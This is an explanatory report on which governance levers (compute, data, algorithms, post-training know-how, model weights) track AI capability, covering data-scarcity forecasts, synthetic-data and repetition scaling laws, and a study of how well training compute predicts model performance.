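# Which governance levers track AI capability when raw data is no longer the bottleneck

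## What does it take to build a dangerous AI system, and what makes an input governable?

AI governance is the laws, policies and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it works through inputs. A government that cannot inspect every model can still license chip exports, require developers to report large training runs, or set rules on who may download a finished system. A *lever* is an input to AI, or a point of access to it, that a government or company can restrict, meter or monitor. A lever becomes a *chokepoint* when few actors control it and others cannot easily bypass it.

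For years developers improved language models mainly by training them on more public text and buying more chips to process it. Once the supply of public text no longer limits progress, a government needs to know which other inputs indicate who can build or obtain a dangerous system, and which inputs, possibly different ones, it can control.

### Four inputs and two shortcuts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses a common description of AI as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data is the material a model learns from. Algorithms include the model's design and the method of training it. Compute is the work done by the chips that run those algorithms. Skilled people have to combine the three, and much of their skill now goes into post-training, the stage after a model's first broad pass through text. This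 report therefore counts post-training know-how as a fourth input, which includes knowing which tasks a model should practise on, how to check its answers, and which settings make a training run work.

There are two ways to skip most of this. One is distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The other is downloading or stealing a finished model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Both require someone else to have already paid for the inputs.

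### One model, from web text to use

Leading developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 is a good example of how a model is built, even though it is neither dangerous nor at the frontier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the process.

The larger version has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training it learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across 5.5 trillion tokens. The text came from web pages, GitHub code repositories, Wikipedia, and academic PDFs, of which the institute's crawler gathered 238 million. Training used 512 Nvidia H100 chips for about nine and a half days, then 1,024 for another 35 days.

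A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic involved:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The European Commission (2025) reaches the same figure for a model of that size in its guidelines on general-purpose AI, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For Olmo 3, the rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds extra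 duties.

A shorter "mid-training" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of this mix synthetic, which mostly means that a model wrote or rewrote it. A small part of the mix consists of reasoning traces from other developers' models, including Google's Gemini, so even this openly documented model relies slightly on competitors' outputs. The institute next trained the model on long documents so that it could handle longer inputs.

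Post-training had three steps. The model first imitated worked examples with long chains of reasoning, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempted problems and received a reward for success, often from an automatic check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pre-training figure. Post-training still took nine of the project's 56 days, partly because theory offers little guidance on the right settings, so know-how in practice meant trying several.

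At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million. This excludes the team's research on smaller models, which produced the recipe.

Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. At two bytes per parameter, Olmo 3's weights fill about 64 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Serving millions of customers takes whole data centres, but an attacker needs only one copy, though long reasoning before each answer increases the compute it needs.

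### What counts as dangerous

In policy, "dangerous capability" means substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, or with automating AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for risky models, covers these areas as well as chemical weapons, and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

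In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model that merely repeats a textbook therefore does not qualify. In cybersecurity, the High threshold includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Automating AI research injures nobody directly, but the concern is that it could make AI improve too quickly. OpenAI would rate a model Critical in this category if it delivered a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

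Other definitions are wider. Barnett also counts any model that somebody could modify into a catastrophically dangerous one, which would include some models that are harmless as released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model it was then testing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter security and monitoring, and confirmed the Critical rating in the accompanying safety report (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, given suitable tools and access, Astra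 can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems, with no human directing each step.

### Two tests for a lever

The first test of an input is whether having it predicts who has the capability. Chip ownership can mislead in both directions, since a company may own many chips but lack the skill to use them, while a small group with almost none may download a capable model. Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also differ greatly in capability. Olmo 3's predecessor, Olmo 2, has a version of the same size that was trained on slightly more pre-training text, so the 6ND rule gives it a slightly higher compute estimate. Yet it scored 4.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while the later Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6%. One pair of models cannot settle how well compute predicts capability in general, but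 it shows why other inputs need measuring too.

The second test is whether the input can be controlled. Sastry and colleagues supply the standard criteria: whether an outsider can detect the input, whether its holder can exclude others from it, whether a regulator can quantify it, and whether it comes from only a few suppliers. They rated each input, and the finished model, as follows.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
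|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The case for governing compute rests mostly on the fact that it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can usually see the building that houses it. Whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. By contrast, a public dataset or method costs next to nothing to copy, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

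Chips and their output are also easy to count, unlike researchers' talent, which has no comparable unit. Another of the Commission's examples, again as PPC Land reports it, estimates compute from hardware alone, equating 370,000 hours of H100 time with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator can therefore estimate a training run's compute from the developer's description of the model or from the data centre's logs, and compare the two estimates.

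Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone built the lithography machines needed to make them. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023. In August 2026, Barnett still found the supply chain extremely concentrated.

The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they don't distinguish between types of the same input. Text from the open web and a private collection of post-training tasks both count as data, but a company can keep only the tasks to itself. It can also keep an algorithm to itself for as long as the algorithm stays secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

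A more serious limit is that compute is easy to govern only in large quantities. Sastry and colleagues accept that a few chips running a copied model are very hard to find, so they argue for overseeing development. Compute oversight also misses small specialised models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human and took less than 10²³ operations to train.

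### First developers and followers

Which developers have a given capability changes over time. Frontier developers, whose best models are at or near the highest level of their day, reach it first, and followers reach it after someone else has shown that it is possible.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how the two groups move. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware turns the money into operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

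p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over the years, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance (the "performance effect"), so the biggest spenders move ahead again. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had already described both effects for data. As an example of how strong the access effect can be, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In this model, large investors reach each dangerous capability first, and everyone else reaches it later.

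Whether it matters that other developers reach a capability later than the leader depends on the harm. Heim and colleagues argue that cheaper training undermines compute controls mainly where the harm depends on a model's absolute capability rather than its lead over rivals. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere. In cybersecurity, the leader's better model may help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

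The best lever can differ between the two groups. Suppose a capability at first takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a large developer owns 100,000 chips while a small group owns 1,000. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about the rate of Olmo 3's chips. The large developer would finish in 29 days and the small group in almost eight years, so a government that wants to know who will be first can watch only the big clusters.

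If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites (the high end is sixtyfold), then after two years the small group would need less than eleven months. Halving its chips would stretch that to 21 months, a real but temporary delay. But if the large developer had published its weights six months after finishing, or a thief had copied them, the small group would have had the capability that same day on a handful of chips, and a limit on its training hardware would have made no difference. The strongest lever for the first developer is therefore the large cluster, while for this follower it is the large developer's security and its decision about releasing the weights.

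## Has data stopped being the bottleneck?

More chips produce a better model only if the developer has enough data to train it on. The best-known forecast of when public text will run short comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

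### How much public text is there?

The 2024 estimate starts from Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimate a median of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

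Much of this text is poor. Based on filtering experiments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, assumes that developers can train on 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. It also assumes that repeating good text during training can multiply the usable stock by up to five. With both adjustments, it estimates about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure includes repeats, the stock of distinct, good text is smaller, perhaps 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

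How fast developers use it up depends on how many tokens they give each parameter. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a fixed compute budget goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Putting D = 20N into the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

C ≈ 0.3D², or D ≈ √(C / 0.3)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 200 per parameter |
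|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, training with a hundred times more compute requires only ten times more text. At that ratio, Epoch AI expects the stock of text to support a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

That date could come sooner (see the last column) because many developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, since smaller models cost less to run. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use the whole stock by 2027 if they "overtrained" by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they did so by a factor of 100, which could be the most profitable choice under some assumptions about demand.

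### How has the forecast fared?

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a trend that would reach 58 trillion in 2026. Openly documented models used well under that. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and the American company Arcee AI trained its largest model on 17 trillion (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Leading American developers rarely publish these counts, so somebody may have used far more. But the largest publicly documented dataset is about a tenth of the estimated stock, and there is no public sign that anyone exhausted that stock in 2025.

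Overtraining, on the other hand, is real. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so the 6ND rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinchilla ratio would call for less than 6 trillion tokens at that budget, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion. (The ratio comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so it fits this design only loosely.)

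Token counts also no longer measure how much human writing is in the training data. Sirovatka and colleagues prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens for Arcee's model. More than 8 trillion were synthetic, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text that a model had rephrased.

Some prominent people in the industry think human text has already run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that it has and the phrase "peak data" from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, but rejects the premise. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes a more moderate view. It argues that shortages of good text already reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs. Progress in 2025 was therefore slower than it would have been with more text, on this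 view, but newer methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the public figures better than either extreme.

### Spending compute instead of text

The Chinchilla law shows why compute can partly stand in for text. It predicts a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

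E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text. Researchers fit the constants to many small training runs.

If D stops growing, a developer can still shrink the second term by enlarging the model. Epoch AI estimates that this could yield as much progress as a further hundredfold increase in compute would under normal scaling. After that, the third term dominates and progress levels off.

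Repeating the text reduces the third term, though less with each pass. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain. In slightly simplified notation it is

D̂ = U × (1 + r\* × (1 − e^(−r/r\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra passes, r\* is a fitted constant, and D̂ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The first repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text, but the total can never exceed U × (1 + r\*). At the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues take from this work, that ceiling is fifteen times the original text. Four passes over 1 trillion tokens would then be worth 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and sixteen passes only 10.2 trillion.

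Repeating data can harm a model, but this formula only allows repeats to become useless. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters, and found that loss eventually rises as data is repeated. The model starts to overfit, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Each extra pass did more damage than the last, and the damage began sooner in larger models.

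They therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law, in its simplest form P × r × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the optimal model under the original law has 700 million parameters and is trained for ten passes over the data. Under the corrected law, it has 2.2 billion parameters and is trained for three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one.

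Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They allowed themselves 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, too many passes raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tried several remedies:

- *Stronger weight decay.* This setting pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. At up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models became better again.
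- *Ensembles.* They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than they projected for a single model of unlimited size.
- *Distillation.* They trained one small model on text from an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size.

An ensemble of five large models did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues project that this factor would rise to 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that also training the model on copies of each passage with random tokens hidden gave another gain, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much text.

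These experiments were tiny. DeepSeek's training set is more than 100,000 times larger than 200 million tokens, and there are reasons to doubt that the gains carry over in full. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reached a similar result in July with a law that covers both repeated and paraphrased text. It replaces D in the Chinchilla law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of derived tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of each relative to a fresh token.

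Their law divides training into three regimes. A run is *compute-bound* while more derived text still lowers the loss, *data-bound* once only fresh text would lower it, and *model-bound* when neither would and the developer needs more parameters.

The compute-bound regime shrinks as models grow. The constants that Qin and colleagues publish imply that, at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition adds the equivalent of at most four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and little more than half for one with 70 billion. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 600 million parameters. If it is roughly right, frontier developers gain the least from repeating text.

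### Rewriting the text

Instead of repeating a document, a developer can have a language model rewrite it, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured in October how much of this is worth doing once the developer pays for the rewriting. Their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

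R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the stock of natural text. The floor E now depends on R, because a mix with more rewrites may resemble the test material more or less closely. F is a penalty for repeating natural text and stays at zero until the developer has used all of T once.

The total cost in compute is

C = 6ND + 4N_rRD

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The rewriter spends about 2N_r operations on each token it reads and another 2N_r on each token it writes, and it does this for RD tokens. The size of the student matters a great deal here. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 100 million, rewriting a tenth of the tokens costs more than training the student. With a student of 22 billion, rewriting a third of the tokens adds less than 2% to the bill.

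In the first set of experiments, where natural text was plentiful, Roberts and colleagues trained student models on a mix of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and rewrites by a small open model called SmolLM2. For predicting general text, the best share of rewrites was under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their law, fitted to small runs, forecast a best share of 32% at 10²² FLOP. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models at that budget, using 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites. The 32% model did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

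That model also predicted text better than its own rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. But the student trained only on natural text already beat the rewriter on six sources, so training on the rewrites added four. The rewriter was still slightly ahead on average, at 0.972 bits per byte against 0.983 (lower is better). The model's compute figure also excludes the 10²³ FLOP already used to train the rewriter.

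Some of the gain also came from what SmolLM2 already knew. It had been trained on better mathematics and code than FineWeb-Edu contains, and for those two subjects the best share of rewrites rose to 100%.

A second set of experiments removed most of this advantage. Roberts and colleagues fixed the natural text at 5 billion tokens and, for each student model, trained a rewriter of the same size on those tokens. The only outside data was 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model. Repeating the natural text led to overfitting once the training budget exceeded three passes. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the budget grew from 3 to 24 passes. So rewriting can stretch a corpus even when the rewriter was trained on little else, at least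 at this scale. Rewriting helped less with a different web dataset.

These results conflict with Qin and colleagues' projection that paraphrasing would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues point to their 22-billion-parameter student, which scored 0.983 with rewrites and 1.061 without. This only partly answers the projection, because about a third of the improvement comes from computer code, where the rewriter had seen better material. The student also had plenty of fresh text, while Qin and colleagues were asking what happens when it runs out. A decisive test would need a model of that size, a fixed corpus, and a rewriter trained only on that corpus.

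### Why hasn't the result been model collapse?

Earlier research suggested that training on model output would make models worse. A sample of a model's writing contains fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than the text the model learned from. If a second model learns from that sample, and a third from the second model's output, rare material disappears and errors build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this "model collapse" in 2024.

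The successful experiments differ from that chain in several ways, most importantly because they usually keep real text in the mix. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text from an earlier model of the same size and design, and the new model did better than the earlier one. Roberts and colleagues started each rewrite from a human document and stopped after one generation. Even so, their 22-billion-parameter model did worse on general text with 100% rewrites than with 32%.

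Variety matters as well. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. When the team had one large model write questions from a rotating set of instructions, the phrasings were too similar, so they trained a separate model to write the questions and randomly varied the type, difficulty, language and imagined reader. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that a model trained on SYNTH would not learn to answer everything confidently.

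Developers still guard against machine-written text they did not generate themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, and Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023. None of these experiments tests what happens after many generations of models have learned from each other's rewrites.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

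Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may lack *quantity* (more examples like those it already has), *quality* (better demonstrations of the same skills), or *coverage* (examples of knowledge and skills missing from its data).

Of the constraints on data, quantity has eased the most. Repetition, stronger regularisation and rewriting all make a given stock of text go further, by a factor of perhaps two to five in small experiments and by an unknown, probably smaller, factor at the frontier.

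The data quality bottleneck has partly eased. The Pleias team trained three otherwise identical 600-million-parameter models, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two got extra post-training. However, a frontier model supplied worked examples for the SYNTH pipeline, so some of the data's quality came from a stronger system. Forethought expects further gains to get harder once training data is better than the best human experts' work, because developers will then have to create quality instead of extracting it from people.

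Of the limits on data, coverage has eased the least. The models trained on SYNTH did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which its developers attribute to the limited set of source articles. A model that rewrites documents can draw only on their contents and what it already knows, so it cannot supply a record of how an experienced researcher chooses the next experiment if neither source contains one. Forethought thinks that automating AI research could require developers to build data for most parts of the work, using recordings of experts or RL environments (automatically checked tasks on which models practise).

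### Can governments still use bulk text as a lever?

An observer can infer little about what a model can do from how much text its developer has, especially now that developers can generate more. Text is also very hard to keep from developers trying to catch up. Common Crawl, a free archive, has collected more than 250 billion web pages. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from datasets that Nvidia has published. Some of Nvidia's text is synthetic, so these developers can also download rewritten text that another company paid to produce.

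Copyright law and limits on crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, are the main existing controls on bulk text. *It's All Training* notes that most crawled pages are under copyright, that some site owners now block AI scraping, and that legal concerns have led to removals from public datasets and confusion over licences. Developers have responded by turning to digitised books, scientific papers and synthetic text. Researchers have also assembled large openly licensed collections, such as Common Corpus and Common Pile.

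These rules may protect authors and publishers well, but they are a poor way to limit dangerous capabilities. Developers keep the copies they already hold, and Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the web's text grows by only about 3% a year, so blocking new pages leaves them with most of the text. The burden probably falls hardest on developers who publish their training data, because rights holders can inspect it, and on newcomers without an old archive or the money for licences, which well-funded frontier developers can pay for.

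Governments may have more influence over data that was never public. Its owners can refuse access, which nobody can do for the open web. Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use private messages at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them. Businesses also guard their internal records, and Forethought reports that AI companies now win customers by promising never to train on their data. Hazardous biological data is a special case, since a developer can leave it out of training.

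A shortage of fresh text makes chips more valuable to frontier developers, because they can use compute to get more from the same documents by training larger models, using ensembles or rewriting the text. Developers behind the frontier with modest ambitions have much less need to do this, since public datasets already hold trillions of tokens.

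## Does training compute predict who reaches the frontier?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. But methods improved over the same years, and the companies with the most chips can also pay for the most sought-after researchers. A government that wants to identify frontier developers by their training compute needs to know how much of their lead comes from the compute itself.

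*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to separate these causes. The three MIT researchers collected training details and test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The title's "secret sauce" is whatever lets one developer get more from the same amount of compute than another.

### Separating compute from skill

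The test is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Here y is a model's score and C is its training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule. The period term δ_t captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods, and has a separate value for each of three periods of about nine months. The developer term ν_j captures one company's lasting advantage, and ε_i is the remainder for each model. Ten major developers have their own term, and the rest fall into three groups by size.

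The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a given improvement raises a model's score less when it is already near the top, and log-odds account for this. The fitted value of β_c is 0.79, so ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so its odds rise to 2.2 to 1 and its score to 2.2/3.2, or 69%. A second tenfold increase raises the score to 83%, and a third to 91%.

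The other terms can also be converted into compute. For the last period, δ_t is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. So a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar developer in the last period.

### How much does compute explain?

The full equation explains about 53% of the variation in scores. Dividing that 53% among the factors is difficult because they overlap. OpenAI's models score well and are also large, so either their developer or their size could explain the scores. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. For example, if compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developer identity alone 30%, and both together 50%, compute would add 40 points when entered first and 20 when entered second,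 for an average of 30. Developer identity would add 30 points when entered first and 10 when entered second, for an average of 20.

Training compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Developer identity accounts for another 14% to 18%, and shared progress for only a few per cent.

In the full sample, 47% of the variation remains unexplained. Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of this. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where hobbyists and companies post modified versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues generally assigned each version its base model's token count, so compute cannot explain why one version outperforms another.

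Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use training compute. Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 60 times as efficiently as the baseline group of small developers, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish them from the small developers. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

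For a typical model, training compute is a mediocre predictor of capability. An official who knew that one model was trained with ten times the compute of another could not be confident that it was more capable.

### The best models and the smallest sufficient ones

Compute matters much more for the best models. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute, and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These percentages depend on the baseline chosen for compute, since a logarithm has no natural zero, but the change between two models does not. The table breaks down that change for the best models, and for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

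| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In this dataset, GPT-4.5 had 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Because scores follow the logarithm of compute, the extra compute has only about four times the effect of shared progress, adding 2.9 to the log-odds compared with 0.7. Starting from Llama 2's 30%, the extra compute alone would have produced a score of 89%, and shared progress alone a score of 46%.

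The right-hand column covers followers. Google's Flan-UL2 needed 10^23.1 FLOP to pass 15%, while Nvidia's Minitron 4B later needed only 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Including smaller developers, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

However, Nvidia made Minitron from a model of 15.6 billion parameters that it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, as described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia removed the model's least important parts and trained the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The 6ND rule gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the retraining and 7.5 × 10²³ for the original model. Counting both, Minitron took about six times more compute than Flan-UL2. A developer that already has a suitable larger model, or can download one, does get the 50-fold saving, but this does not show how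 little compute a developer could use to reach that score without such a model.

### Problems with the compute figures

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 closed models, including this one, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they warn are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, roughly what Olmo 3's chips achieved, that is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have taken more than three years to reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

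Epoch AI has also published a lower estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but appears to have inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. Using it to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular.

A likely cause of the error is that many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. 6ND should count only these active parameters, because the others are not used in that token's computation. Thompson's estimates of such models' total parameter counts can still be good. He put xAI's Grok 3 at 3 trillion, and the company's chief executive later gave the same number.

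According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when applied to the active parameters and 6 × 10²⁵ when applied to all of them. The higher estimate matches the figure in the MIT study. However, DeepSeek reports 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, and each chip would have had to run at several times its maximum speed to do 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

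Correcting these figures weakens the main finding but does not overturn it. On the chip-based estimate, compute grew 150-fold to 700-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, instead of 5,000-fold. If β_c stays at 0.79, compute still contributes 1.7 to 2.3 of the total 2.5 rise in log-odds.

The study's own check is less favorable to compute. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the 16 estimated models, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model in the last period, and compute still seemed to contribute the most, at +1.5. But counting only active parameters would reduce that contribution to about +0.5, less than the +0.7 from shared progress. These corrections are rough, since better data would also change β_c. They suggest that compute is probably the largest single cause of frontier progress in this period, but that the headline figure of "80–90%" is much more exact than the data allow.

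In the regressions for major developers, ten times more compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds among the smaller half of their models, but only 0.47 among the larger half, enough to raise a score from 50% to 61%. Returns to compute may be lower for larger models. But errors in the compute estimates would also make the effect look smaller, and the estimates are least accurate for the largest models.

### What the regression leaves out

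Mertens and colleagues could count fine-tuning tokens only where developers disclosed them, and most did not. The 6ND rule also omits the many attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. These omissions mattered little when post-training was about 1% of total compute, but they matter more for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

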